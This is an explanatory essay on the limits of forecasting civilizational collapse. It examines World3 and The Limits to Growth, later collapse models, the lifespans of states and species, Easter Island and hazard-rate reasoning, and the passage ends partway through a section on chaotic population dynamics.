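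In the "standard run" of *The Limits to Growth*, which assumes no great change in how the world works, resources run short and industry collapses in the first half of the twenty-first century. Population keeps growing for a while because there are so many young people, then falls as food and medical care become scarce. The run starts with enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Doubling the supply doesn't help much. If use grows by 4 per cent a year, a 250-year supply lasts 60 years and a 500-year supply lasts 76. In the run with doubled resources, industry grows larger and pollution causes the collapse instead. In another run, population stays constant after 1975, but industry keeps growing until it uses up its resources and collapses.

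### Behaviour modes and blunt statements

Meadows and colleagues wanted to find the "behavior mode" of the world system, meaning whether it would level off, oscillate or collapse. They insisted that their graphs were not exact predictions, and they left the vertical scales off on purpose. They compared their aim to knowing that a ball thrown into the air will come down, without knowing when or where.

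But *The Limits to Growth* (1972) also states that, without major change, population and industrial growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". This conditional forecast, with a deadline of about 2072, is more modest than a forecast of collapse.

The publicity was less careful. Hecox (1976) recounts in *Limits to Growth Revisited* that Club of Rome members were contacting heads of state by the summer of 1971 to warn them where their policies might lead, and that the publisher hired a public relations firm for the launch. A magazine summed up the research under the headline "Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away". Nordhaus (1992), an economist and longstanding critic of the model, attributes its eager audience partly to worries about population and pollution and, after 1973, to soaring oil prices.

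Some readers made the opposite mistake and attacked forecasts that the book did not contain. The turning points in every published scenario come after 2000, yet the most persistent claim is that the book predicted resources would run out by 1990. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) partly blames the modellers for presenting an illustration of their ideas as something more scientific.

### Why a good fit proves little

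World3 had a great deal of freedom to fit the trends from 1900 to 1970, which weakens a common argument for it. Its defenders often point to how well it has matched events, and Dennis Meadows said at the outset that its numbers were good because it reproduced those trends. The model has about 150 equations and more than 400 constants and other numbers, according to *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), an American Scientist column whose writer translated it line by line. Only 12 of the equations describe stocks, such as population, and 21 describe flows. Most of the others are estimates of how one thing influences another, and the team had hardly any data for some of them. For example, they assumed that ten times as much pollution would barely affect how long people live and that a hundred times as much would affect it greatly.

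Data from after 1972 provide a better test. Graham Turner of the University of Melbourne compared three of the book's scenarios with the record in 2008, 2012 and 2014, and each time found that the standard run fitted best. The 2014 paper, *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, warned that the early stages of collapse could appear soon. Quiggin (2015), in *Is global collapse imminent?*, described Turner's choice of a date, 2015, as "a pretty big call". World industrial production was higher in 2019 than in 2015.

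In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington (2021) repeated the test with the 2004 revision of the model, using ten variables and four scenarios. The table shows how far, in per cent, the model's figures were above or below the latest observed values for four of the variables.

| | Standard run | Double resources | High technology | Stabilized world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −6 | −5 | −5 | −11 |
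| Food per person | −15 | −14 | −12 | −10 |
| Human welfare | −4 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Ecological footprint | +15 | +19 | +18 | +13 |
| What happens later | Collapse from depletion | Collapse from pollution | Moderate decline | No collapse |

Herrington counted how often each scenario came closest to the data, allowing ties. High technology was closest seven times, double resources six, the standard run four and the stabilized world three. Growth stops within a decade or so in both of the leading scenarios, but only double resources ends in collapse.

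These scores do little to show which scenario is right, because the scenarios had barely diverged by the time of the comparison. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it was more likely under the first. If a scenario that ends in collapse and one that doesn't both put the population of 2020 within a few per cent of the true figure, that figure is almost no help in choosing between them. The stabilized world doesn't adopt its new policies until 2002. Herrington also set several data series equal to the model's values in 1990, which removes any earlier disagreement.

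The comparison is weakest on resources, which cause the collapse in the standard run. Herrington measured them as the fraction of the 1900 stock remaining. On that scale the standard run and the run with twice the resources produce the same curve, so this measure could not distinguish them, although they differ only in their assumed resources. Herrington acknowledged in the thesis behind the paper, *Update to Limits to Growth* (2020, under the earlier name Branderhorst), that a few more years of data could reverse the ranking.

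Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model itself. They used a computer to vary 35 of its parameters one at a time and kept the changes that reduced the overall error over the past fifty years. The resulting error was 18 per cent lower than in the standard run. In the new run, resource depletion causes collapse between 2024 and 2030, and pollution peaks about fifty years later than in the standard run.

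Some of the adjusted values are hard to believe. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116, and the share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75 to 102 per cent, which is impossible. A search like this finds values that reproduce past curves, whether or not those values are realistic. The fit for human welfare got worse. Nebel and colleagues also found that the standard run fit the data slightly better than the run with double resources, the reverse of Herrington's ranking.

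They write that the relationships in the model hold only while the curves are rising, because people would reorganize their economies during a collapse. They also write that the timing of the peak is unreliable, which is a large concession because the timing is the main thing the recalibration adds.

The first years of their window have not matched the new run, in which industrial output peaks by about 2023 and is slumping by 2025. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* adds figures for world vehicle production to the recalibrated curve and finds that they do not follow the slump. Record fossil fuel use in 2025 does not fit a slump either. This evidence counts against the dates, but does not rule out a later collapse.

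### Small changes to the numbers

Meadows and colleagues admitted that many of their numbers were rough. Their case therefore depended on the claim that the structure of the feedback loops determines whether a system grows, oscillates or collapses, and that the numbers affect only when and how fast this happens.

In the 1970s P. J. Vermeulen and D. C. J. de Jongh systematically varied the model's parameters. They found that fairly small changes to a few of them could alter a run dramatically and even prevent the population collapse. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* concludes from their work that the model's builders must have tuned some parameters to get the published results. Herrington reports that Turner later repeated runs with the critics' changes and still found overshoot and collapse.

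Both findings may be right. The graphs end in 2100, so a change that delays the collapse until 2120 keeps it from appearing on them. Output still has to fall eventually if industry depends on a stock that can only shrink and nothing replaces it. The behaviour mode is robust in that sense because the modellers built it in. But changing a parameter by a tenth can move the collapse by several decades, so the result is not robust as a prediction for the next hundred years.

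### Nordhaus, Hayek and ul Haq

In "Measurement without Data" (1973), Nordhaus accused Forrester of making up the relationships between variables in his earlier model instead of estimating them. He added that some contradicted the evidence, such as the link between income and birth rates. Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied in *The debate on World dynamics* that Nordhaus had examined income on its own, whereas births in the model also depend on food, crowding and pollution. An article on Resilience adds that economists are trained to expect smooth change and so overlook sudden crashes.

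The reply has some merit, since a comparison of rich and poor countries mixes all these influences together. But the measurements are still missing, and no law comparable to those of physics connects hospital spending with life expectancy. American Scientist draws a contrast with climate models, which also calculate stocks, flows and feedbacks decades ahead but rely on well-understood physics and on measurements whose errors scientists have studied for years.

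The economist Friedrich Hayek, known for defending free markets, criticized the book in his 1974 Nobel lecture. According to Halpern (2025), in *The geo-politics of resilience*, Hayek objected that such models assume perfect information and an unchanging world, and leave no room for what people might invent. The objection about invention is a version of Popper's argument. The other is unfair to the book, which calls its information incomplete and argues that politicians rely on mental models with the same gaps, only hidden. It is a fairer criticism of how some of the modellers used their results. Forrester advised a congressional committee to curb investment in industry and food production to slow population growth. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, also concluded that Forrester and Meadows overstated the model's suitability for guiding policy.

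Other economists, including Robert Solow, complained that World3 has no price mechanism to make people switch to substitutes when something becomes scarce. Herrington answers that actual prices leave out much of the cost of pollution and that governments still subsidize fossil fuels. This is a good answer for pollution but a weaker one for metals, because their owners can raise prices as supplies run low.

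The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq, who later created the Human Development Index, objected that the model assumes population, capital and pollution will grow exponentially but the technology to extend resources and fight pollution will not. He thought the book was alarmist, but also complacent because it ignored the social and political problems that its remedy would create. He wrote that zero growth offered the developing world "only a prospect of despair".

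The modellers reply that they did test technology, using generous assumptions. One run doubles resources and, from 1975, cuts the need for newly mined materials to a quarter. Another also cuts pollution per unit of output to a quarter. But each of these improvements happens only once, while output keeps growing. If output grows by 4 per cent a year, it cancels out a fourfold cut in pollution per unit in 35 years. If pollution per unit also fell by 4 per cent a year, total pollution would stay level.

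The 2004 version of the model allowed technology to keep improving, by 4 per cent a year in the high-technology scenario. Output and welfare still decline in that scenario because the technology becomes increasingly expensive, but they no longer collapse. So ul Haq was at least partly right that the assumption about technology had produced the earlier collapse. A feedback diagram cannot show whether such progress can continue for a century or whether people will pay for it.

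### Forests, the Sun and a 10 per cent chance of survival

*Deforestation and world population sustainability* (Bologna and Aquino, 2020) uses a model that, unlike World3, is small enough to check by hand. The paper concludes that humanity has less than a 10 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophic collapse, and that the point of no return is probably two to four decades away.

Their first two equations describe people and trees:

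dN/dt = rN(1 − N/(βR))

dR/dt = r′R(1 − R/R_c) − a₀NR

N is the world's population and R is the area of forest. The first equation is the logistic equation with a carrying capacity of βR, so each square kilometre of forest supports β people. In the second equation, forest regrows slowly towards its original area, R_c, while each person clears the fraction a₀ of the remaining forest every year. As forest disappears, the carrying capacity falls until it meets the rising population. Bologna and Aquino call this the no-return point, because population falls from then on.

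They set r at 1 per cent a year, r′ at 0.1 per cent, R_c at 60 million square kilometres and a₀ at one part in a trillion per person per year. The model starts in 2000 with 6 billion people and 40 million square kilometres of forest. They estimate β in two ways. Assuming that the intact forests could have supported 10 billion people gives about 170, while using data on how population has grown gives 700 to 900. The no-return point comes 22 years after the start with a β of 170, which they consider the most realistic value, and 130 years after the start with a β of 700.

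The first deadline fell in 2022, two years after the paper appeared. With the lower value of β, which is 170, 40 million square kilometres of forest can support only 6.8 billion people, but the paper gives the population as 7.5 billion. Solving the equations with this value gives a peak population of less than 6.1 billion, which the world passed in 2000. The lower value was therefore already inconsistent with the actual population when the paper was published, and the estimate of two to four decades depends on it.

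The third equation describes technology:

dT/dt = αTξ(t)

T is the level of technology, which Bologna and Aquino measure by energy use, and α is its growth rate. The random variable ξ switches between 1 and 0, so technology grows exponentially for a few years, pauses, and grows again. In the model, humanity avoids collapse if T reaches 4 × 10²⁶ watts, the power output of the Sun, before the no-return point. Bologna and Aquino ran the simulation 10,000 times for each set of parameters and counted the runs in which this happened.

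The model is a strange test of whether people can preserve forests. Technology (T) does not appear in the forest equation, so it has no effect on trees until civilization captures all the Sun's energy, at which point the problem disappears. Planting trees, eating less beef or farming existing land better can't help in the model. Every run in which civilization fails to capture all that energy counts as a collapse, even if the population peaks and then declines slowly.

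The assumed growth rate is as unrealistic as the target of matching the Sun's output. Bologna and Aquino set α at 0.345, which doubles energy use every two years, because the number of transistors on a chip once doubled at that pace. At that rate, energy use would reach the Sun's output after 91 years of uninterrupted growth. At the rate in Murphy's calculation, which is close to the real one, it would take 1,350 years, and no society in the model would get there before collapsing.

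Even the 10 per cent figure depends on the starting date. In the simulations, periods of growth last four years on average and pauses last one, so reaching the Sun's output takes about 113 years. If the 130 years were counted from 2000, most runs would succeed. But the simulations start from the current population of 7.5 billion, which shortens the deadline to about 97 years when β is 700, so almost no runs succeed.

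Bologna and Aquino assume that deforestation per person stays constant, arguing that a big change within a few decades is hard to imagine. They took the rate from satellite measurements of 2.3 million square kilometres of forest lost between 2000 and 2012. The same measurements showed 0.8 million square kilometres of new forest. With today's population, their equation implies a net loss of about 330,000 square kilometres a year. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that the net loss averaged 41,000 square kilometres a year between 2015 and 2025, down from 107,000 in the 1990s. It estimates that 41.4 million square kilometres of forest remain.

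Their equations can be run again from 2025, with 8.2 billion people and that forest area.

| People supported per km² (β) | Rate of clearing | Years to the no-return point |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | Any | Already passed |
| 700 | As published | About 90 |
| 700 | Fitted to gross deforestation, 109,000 km² a year | About 170 |
| 700 | Fitted to net loss, 41,000 km² a year | About 225 |

In the last row, population reaches nearly 19 billion before it peaks, which no demographer expects. If it stayed at 10 billion, the forests would take about a thousand years to shrink to the area the model requires for that many people. None of these is a sensible forecast either, because nobody knows how many people a square kilometre of forest supports, or whether such a number is meaningful. Losing a rainforest can do great harm long before it limits the world's population.

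### Elites, commoners and what such models can show

The 2014 HANDY ("Human and Nature Dynamics") model by Safa Motesharrei, Jorge Rivas and Eugenia Kalnay adds inequality. It divides society into commoners, who produce everything, and elites, who only consume, and includes a stock of nature and a store of wealth. Stored wealth lets the elites keep consuming after the commoners begin to go hungry, an effect similar to that of a delay in World3. Society can collapse because people exhaust nature, or because the elites take so much that the commoners die off while nature recovers. A more equal society that uses nature slowly can reach a steady state. The model shows that inequality could be enough to cause a collapse, but its numbers do not describe any actual society. *Data adaptation in HANDY economy-ideology model* (2019) varies the birth rates of both classes from 1 to 7 per cent a year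 in a sensitivity analysis. *Revisiting the Human and Nature Dynamics model* (2019) examines the conditions under which a simpler relative of HANDY collapses or settles down, but does not estimate how likely those conditions are.

The proportion of a model's runs that end in collapse depends on which assumptions the modellers chose to vary, and by how much. Supporters of *The Limits to Growth* sometimes treat this proportion as evidence. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) reports their argument that most runs of World3 end in collapse under varying assumptions. Running the model mostly with rapid technical progress would produce a different proportion. *Understanding World Models* observes that, with global models in general, one can find a simulation that "leads to any given degree of disaster". To turn runs into a probability, a modeller would need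 to know how likely each set of input values is, and how likely it is that the equations omit something important.

These models can show how a collapse could happen and which remedies might fail. In World3, doubling the world's resources could make a later crash worse, and stopping population growth would not save an industry that was using up its ores. Neither result was obvious before the model was run, and both are useful warnings for planners who consider one problem at a time. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) uses a model in this limited way, to describe how either a shortage of resources or a build-up of waste could push a closed system past a threshold. It states that the model is "not a calibrated prediction" and that which of the two would happen first on the real Earth is an empirical problem.

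## Past societies and species as evidence

One can count how often past societies have ended instead of running a model. The count gives a base rate, which is how often an event occurred among past cases that seem similar enough to the present one (the reference class). Historians have dated the beginning and end of several hundred states, and palaeontologists have estimated how long many species lasted. But a base rate describes only the kind of event counted, and the fall of a dynasty is not much like the end of industrial society.

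### How long states last

In "The Life-Spans of Empires" (2011), the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman examined 41 empires that existed between about 3000 BCE and 600 CE. They lasted 220 years on average. Many ended young, and a few lasted a very long time. This pattern fits a constant hazard rate, which is the probability per year that something ends, given that it has not ended yet. If the hazard rate is μ, the share of empires still standing after t years is

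e^(−μt)

and the average lifespan is 1/μ. An average of 220 years means a hazard rate of about 0.45 per cent a year. Age makes no difference, so an empire in its third century is as likely to last another fifty years as one that has just formed.

*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) found the same pattern among 168 empires, which lasted 298 years on average. At that rate, an empire of any age has about a 29 per cent chance of ending within the next century. Most gave little warning before they ended. Those that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until the end, while only the longer-lived ones shrank noticeably first.

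Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, studied a larger sample of 324 states that existed before 1800 and found instead that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed, then levelled off. They suggest that states may lose resilience through environmental damage, growing inequality or increasing complexity. Start and end dates alone cannot show which of these, if any, is responsible.

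Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers choose states. Ciliberti's data include the Third Reich and Queen Zenobia's kingdom of Palmyra, which lasted only a few years. Scheffer and colleagues used the MOROS database, which includes a state only if its institutions could work without relying on the ruler's charisma (Kemp 2024, *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*). This rule leaves out kingdoms that fell apart when their founders died, so young states look safer than they were. The levelling off of risk after two centuries is also ambiguous. If fragile states fall early, the survivors are mostly sturdy, and the average risk can stop rising even while each state grows weaker.

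### When has a state ended?

The Byzantine Empire's lifespan depends heavily on how the empire is defined. In Arbesman's data, which Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints, it begins in 395 and lasts 350 years. From the same starting date, it lasted 809 years if it ended when Crusaders partitioned it in 1204, or 1,058 if it ended when the Ottomans took Constantinople in 1453. Ciliberti's database treats Rome and Byzantium as a single empire but counts every Chinese dynasty separately.

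Arbesman's dates come from charts of how much land each empire controlled, so an ending in that data is mainly a loss of territory. Ciliberti uses the conventional dates in atlases and encyclopedias. In MOROS, an ending is a significant change in a state's form, function or sovereignty. Kemp acknowledges that this can mean anything from the breakdown of political and economic institutions to a coup that replaces one Chinese dynasty with another. Rome's change from a republic to an empire also counts. By that standard, the French state has ended several times since 1789, though most French people kept farming and paying taxes throughout.

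The hazard rate of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 per cent a year therefore measures political endings. Whole societies must collapse less often, but these databases do not show how much less often. Kemp writes that MOROS would be far more useful if it separated real collapses from changes of elite. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* gives a rough indication from a simulation of the Old World, in which 30 per cent of states broke down from within and neighbouring states annexed the rest.

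Many archaeologists dispute even the famous cases of collapse. *Questioning Collapse*, a 2010 book edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, argued that people usually reorganized their societies instead of vanishing. Millions of people still speak Mayan languages, and cities in northern Yucatán flourished after those further south had emptied. The Maya did not disappear, but their society in the central lowlands did collapse, and the region lost most of its people and stayed sparsely populated for a thousand years.

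A sample of only fallen empires can also mislead, because any curve fitted to it has to end in a fall. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026) fits a single curve of rise, peak and decline to the territory of many empires, all of which have fallen, and suggests that universal constraints may govern them.

### Tainter and the cost of solving problems

Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, finds that theories attributing collapse to drought, invasion, epidemics or class conflict share a weakness. The societies that fell had usually survived many earlier droughts and invasions, so a theory needs to explain why the last one was fatal.

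Joseph Tainter argues in *Social complexity and sustainability* (2006) that societies gradually use up their capacity to respond to problems. In his account, people usually solve problems by adding complexity, such as more officials, specialists, rules or equipment, all of which take labour, money or energy. They first try solutions that need few resources and work well, so later ones need more and achieve less. Eventually a society uses so much to maintain its existing arrangements that it has little left for the next emergency. It may then collapse, which for Tainter means a rapid loss of complexity.

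American dairy farming between 1850 and 1910 shows how returns can diminish. Farmers extended milking into the winter, fed their cows better and kept their barns cleaner. Each cow gave 50 per cent more milk, but output per unit of labour fell by 17.5 per cent, so each cow must have taken about 80 per cent more work. Rome is the best-known larger case. Plunder paid for its early conquests, but later emperors had to defend long frontiers that brought in little revenue, and they debased the coinage to cover the cost.

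The theory accounts well for Rome's growing weakness, but it is hard to test because there is no common measure of complexity or its benefits. For American health care, Tainter divides life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health. This index fell by more than half between 1930 and 1982 because the share spent on health roughly tripled, while life expectancy, which could hardly have tripled too, rose by about fifteen years. A falling average return does not show that the extra spending was a poor use of money, let alone that it made the country fragile.

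Tainter also recognizes outcomes other than collapse. A society can deliberately simplify, as the Byzantines did after losing their richest provinces to the Arabs in the seventh century. It can also support more complexity with new energy, as industrial countries have done with coal and oil. The theory does not predict which of these will happen. Yet Tainter told Utah State University that once returns decline, collapse becomes "a mathematical likelihood", needing little more than enough time. The same is true of any event with a fixed chance of happening each year, whether or not returns are declining. The theory does not provide that chance, so it cannot be used to estimate whether collapse would take fifty years or five thousand.

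### Kemp's Goliaths

Luke Kemp, who built MOROS, put forward a broader theory in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that he avoids the word "civilization" because rulers have used it as propaganda. He prefers "Goliath" for a society made up of violently enforced dominance hierarchies, such as masters over slaves and men over women. Goliaths arose where rulers could easily seize and store food, a small group could monopolize the best weapons, and people had nowhere else to go. New Guinea began farming about as early as Egypt, but its yams, taro and bananas spoil quickly, and it never developed a state. Kemp argues that wealth and power become more concentrated as a Goliath ages, until inequality makes it unstable.

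The theory is plausible, but testing it would require comparing unequal states with equal ones, and there are few equal ones to study. Kemp's examples of cities without obvious rulers include the Indus Valley cities and, after an early autocratic period, Teotihuacan in Mexico. But people eventually abandoned the Indus cities too, and the centre of Teotihuacan burned in about the sixth century.

Kemp also argues that collapses have usually been good for most people, according to a summary of his talk in NDIAS's *EHUM Talk* (2023). For example, people grew taller after the western Roman Empire fell. They may have been better off without its taxes, but height can also increase because fewer survivors share the same land. According to Peace Magazine's *Goliath’s Curse* (2026), Kemp knows that 99.99 per cent of the people of those millennia are missing from the historical record.

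The Kirkus review of *Goliath's Curse* quotes the book as putting the average lifespan of states at 326 years and that of the largest states at only 155. The pattern is less striking in *Cliopatria*, a database with nearly 700 large political entities, most of which lasted a few centuries whatever their size. The contrast may depend on which states count as the largest.

These lifespans don't support the forecast that attracted the most attention when the book came out. Tangermann, in *Expert Says Collapse of Human Civilization Looks Like the Most Likely Scenario*, quotes Kemp as saying that nobody can put a date on doomsday but that "self-termination is most likely". States have ended hundreds of times in 5,000 years, and humanity has survived every time. Kemp may have good reasons for expecting worse, but they have to come from what is new, such as nuclear weapons and a single world economy,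 rather than from a historical base rate.

### Easter Island

Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, seems to offer a more direct comparison with the Earth, because it is small, isolated and hard to leave. Dutch crews who arrived in 1722 found perhaps 3,000 people, hundreds of giant stone statues and almost no trees. In the story Jared Diamond popularized in *Collapse* (2005), the island once held 15,000 people or more. They cut down their palm forest, the soil eroded, and they could no longer build canoes for fishing. War and famine then destroyed most of the population in the seventeenth century. Diamond called the parallels with the modern world "chillingly obvious".

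The economists James Brander and Scott Taylor turned this story into a model in 1998. In simplified notation, their equations are

dS/dt = rS(1 − S/K) − cLS

dL/dt = L(φcS − m)

S is the stock of forest and soil, and L is the number of people. The stock regrows towards its maximum, K, at a rate of up to r, while each person harvests a fraction c of what remains. Without a harvest, the population would shrink at rate m, and φ measures how much a larger harvest adds to population growth.

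Brander and Taylor started with 40 settlers in the year 400 and let the forest regrow by at most 4 per cent a decade. With their values, the modelled population peaks at about 10,000 around 1200 and falls below 4,000 by 1722. If the trees regrow at up to 35 per cent a decade, the population hardly overshoots and settles at about 42,000. Brander and Taylor used this difference to explain why Polynesian islands with faster-growing palms had not suffered the same decline.

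The modelers chose their parameter values partly to match what archaeologists then believed, so the match was not independent evidence of a crash. Later radiocarbon dating also suggested that people first settled the island in about 1200, when the model's population is already at its peak.

Two studies in 2024 found no sign of the crash. Dylan Davis and colleagues used satellite images to map the island's rock gardens, where farmers covered the soil with stones to keep it moist and fertile. The gardens occupied about 0.76 square kilometres, compared with earlier estimates of roughly 4 to 21. Together with fish and other crops, they could have fed around 3,000 people, fewer than the 17,000 some researchers had proposed.

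Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues then analysed the genomes of 15 islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950. A population crash leaves traces in DNA, because the descendants of a few survivors share many recent ancestors. The genomes instead fitted a small founding group that grew steadily until the nineteenth century.

Neither study can rule out a milder decline. Fifteen genomes may not reveal a modest drop followed by recovery, and the estimate from the gardens depends on their yields and on how much food people grew elsewhere. In 2020 Mauricio Lima and colleagues argued from radiocarbon dates that the population fell several times as the climate changed and the palms disappeared. Robert DiNapoli and colleagues replied the following year that they had analyzed similar evidence and found no crash before Europeans came. Researchers at Columbia University reported in 2025 that a severe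 drought began around 1550 and lasted more than a century. They linked it to changes in ritual and social life but did not take it as evidence that the population collapsed.

The island did suffer a well-documented collapse later. Peruvian slavers carried off about 1,500 people in 1862 and 1863, the few who returned brought smallpox, and by 1877 only about 110 people remained. Roman lists theories that attribute a collapse on the island to deforestation, rats, class conflict or contact with Europeans, but only contact with Europeans explains a collapse that historians are sure took place.

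This weakens the arguments that use the island as a model of the Earth. Mauro Bologna, whose forest model gave humanity less than a 10 per cent chance of avoiding collapse, published a similar model of Easter Island with J. C. Flores in 2008. If the island's population did not crash when the forest disappeared, the best-known example of the collapse such models describe did not happen. Even a real crash would be only one case, remembered because it was dramatic. People have lived on Tikopia, another small and remote Pacific island, for about 3,000 years.

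The new evidence does not make Easter Island a model of success either. The islanders lost their forest, probably in part because rats ate the palm nuts, and they adapted by farming among stones. But the adaptation of about 3,000 farmers to this loss is not evidence that eight billion people could do without fertile soil or a stable climate.

### How long species last

The fossil record provides a base rate for extinction. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites estimates for mammals of up to 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, which implies an average species lifespan of about 560,000 years. Another fossil estimate is 0.4, which implies 2.5 million years. For hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, the median species lifespan was between 620,000 and 970,000 years.

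*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use this to rule out high rates of natural extinction. If the annual extinction rate is μ, the probability of surviving that long is e^(−200,000μ). This probability is one in a million for a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, and one in ten for a rate of 1 in 87,000. The true rate is therefore almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the second. These limits correspond to extinction risks of about 0.7 and 0.1 per cent per century.

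One objection is that nobody can observe their own extinction, so people will always find that their species has survived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that a species facing a high risk would probably develop science quickly or not at all. Its scientists would then look back on a short history instead of humanity's 200,000 years. In their basic model, correcting for this effect raises the limits by less than a factor of two. The correction becomes large only if scientific observers almost never appear early, which the team considers implausible.

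These limits cover only risks that have stayed the same or declined, such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years of a 200,000-year record, so almost none of that record helps estimate the risk they pose. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk in that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an assumption, and *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a great range of environments.

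Extinctions of other animals show how wrong a forecast based on the natural rate can be when conditions change. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* gives a background rate of two extinctions per 10,000 species per century. A forecaster who applied this rate in 1900 to the 29,400 vertebrate species in that study would have expected about seven extinctions by 2020, but there were about 543.

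In *The Decline and Fall of the Human Empire* (2025), the palaeontologist Henry Gee makes the much bolder forecast that humans will die out within about 10,000 years unless they settle in space fairly soon. His reasons include falling fertility, low genetic diversity and damage to the environment. At the highest extinction rate for mammals, the chance of extinction in 10,000 years is under 2 per cent. A 95 per cent chance would require a constant rate of about 1 in 3,300 a year, which is also well above the limit for natural causes. The forecast must therefore depend entirely on modern conditions.

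Falling fertility could cause human extinction on Gee's timescale if it never recovered. A population of eight billion that halves every 200 years would fall to one person after 33 halvings, or about 6,600 years. But the decline would have to continue that long in every culture. A group that kept having larger families would make up a growing share of the population, and its growth could eventually end the decline. The fossil record contains no case of a widespread species whose members chose to have few offspring, so it cannot show whether such a decline would end in extinction.

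Some forecasters try to do without a reference class. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reasoned that if we are not observing something at a special moment, there is a 95 per cent chance that we are in the middle 95 per cent of its existence. Its future should then last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. For a species 200,000 years old, that means between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. The doomsday argument, which is unrelated to the 1960 doomsday equation, counts births instead of years. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* puts the number of people born so far at about 117 billion, with 132 million more each year. Gott's 95 per cent range then becomes 23 to 35,000 years. The same reasoning gives two very different ranges for the same species because it doesn't determine whether to count years or births. In 1969 Gott gave the Berlin Wall an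 even chance of falling within 2.7 to 24 years, and it did fall in that period. But the method ignores everything else known about its subject, so it is useful mainly when nothing else is known.

### What eighty years can show

No worldwide industrial society has collapsed yet, and many people find this reassuring. The hazard formula shows how little it proves. If the hazard rate stays at μ, the chance that the event happens within t years is

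1 − e^(−μt)

The last column of the table gives the chance that the event does not happen in 80 years, which is about the time since the Second World War.

| Yearly hazard | Within a century | Within a millennium | No event in 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 92% |
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | 45% |
| 3.7% | 98% | Practically 100% | 5% |

Eighty years without a collapse rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only yearly risks of collapse above roughly 3.7 per cent. A society with a yearly risk of 1 per cent will probably collapse within a century, yet it has a 45 per cent chance of lasting eighty years without a collapse, as ours has. Ruling out a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent at the same confidence would take about 3,000 years without a collapse, and ruling out 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000.

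Someone who thought in 1945 that yearly collapse risks of 0.1 and 1 per cent were equally likely should, given the record since then, now favour the lower one by about two to one. But this doesn't come close to showing that the system is safe, and even a low yearly risk adds up. Nobody would notice the difference between yearly risks of 0.01 and 0.1 per cent in a lifetime, but over a thousand years a society would probably survive the lower risk and probably collapse under the higher one.

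The risk can also change over time. New weapons could raise it, while treaties or better crop storage could lower it. Suppose it starts at 0.1 per cent a year and halves every century. The risks of successive centuries then add up to a finite total, and the chance of never suffering the event is about 82 per cent. If the risk instead stays at 0.1 per cent a year, the event will almost certainly happen eventually. An optimist about the very long run therefore has to argue that people will keep reducing the risk, and past survival does not show that they will.

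### A single connected world

No earlier society was worldwide, and some people reject all these comparisons for that reason. The difference matters because when a state fell in the past, its neighbours often took over its land, and refugees could move beyond the disaster. A world society has no neighbours, so it cannot end in annexation, the most common ending in the simulation of the Old World. But the largest empires in that simulation all broke down from within.

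Connections between countries can also worsen shocks or soften them. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) cites the 2007–2008 financial crisis and Covid-19 as shocks that these connections made worse. But trade also lets a country buy food from another when its harvest fails, which a medieval kingdom often could not do.

Around 1200 BCE, several eastern Mediterranean states that traded with one another fell within a few decades. This is only a partial precedent for global collapse, because Egypt survived in a weaker form and most of the world's people had nothing to do with these states. The episode shows that connected states can fall together, but a few regional cases are not enough to estimate a rate of global collapse.

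Suppose there are 200 states, each with a 29 per cent chance of ending in the next century. If their fates were independent, about 58 would be expected to end, and the chance of all 200 ending would be less than 1 in 10^100. If they were so closely connected that one could not end without the rest, the chance of all 200 ending would be 29 per cent. Both calculations use the same average lifespan but differ in how strongly the states depend on one another, which cannot be determined from a list of their start and end dates.

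## Why societies and ecosystems resist long-range prediction

More data might show how strongly today's states depend on one another, but how much it would improve long-range prediction depends on what makes prediction hard. In some systems, small measurement errors grow until the forecast is worthless, and better data help only a little. Some systems change abruptly at a threshold whose position nobody knows. Better data could help much more in locating such thresholds, though collecting the data may take centuries. Better data help least with forecasts that people hear and act on.

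### Errors that double

The logistic equation describes smooth growth towards a ceiling. Insects that breed once a year and then die may follow a version that moves in jumps:

next year's x = r·x(1 − x)

Here x is the population as a fraction of the largest possible one, and r sets how fast it grows. In the 1970s the ecologist Robert May drew attention to how strangely this equation can behave. If r is 2.5, the population settles at 0.6 from almost any starting point, so an error in the first count soon stops mattering. If r is 4, the population almost never settles. A very large generation leaves its offspring little to eat, so a very small one follows, and then the population grows again.

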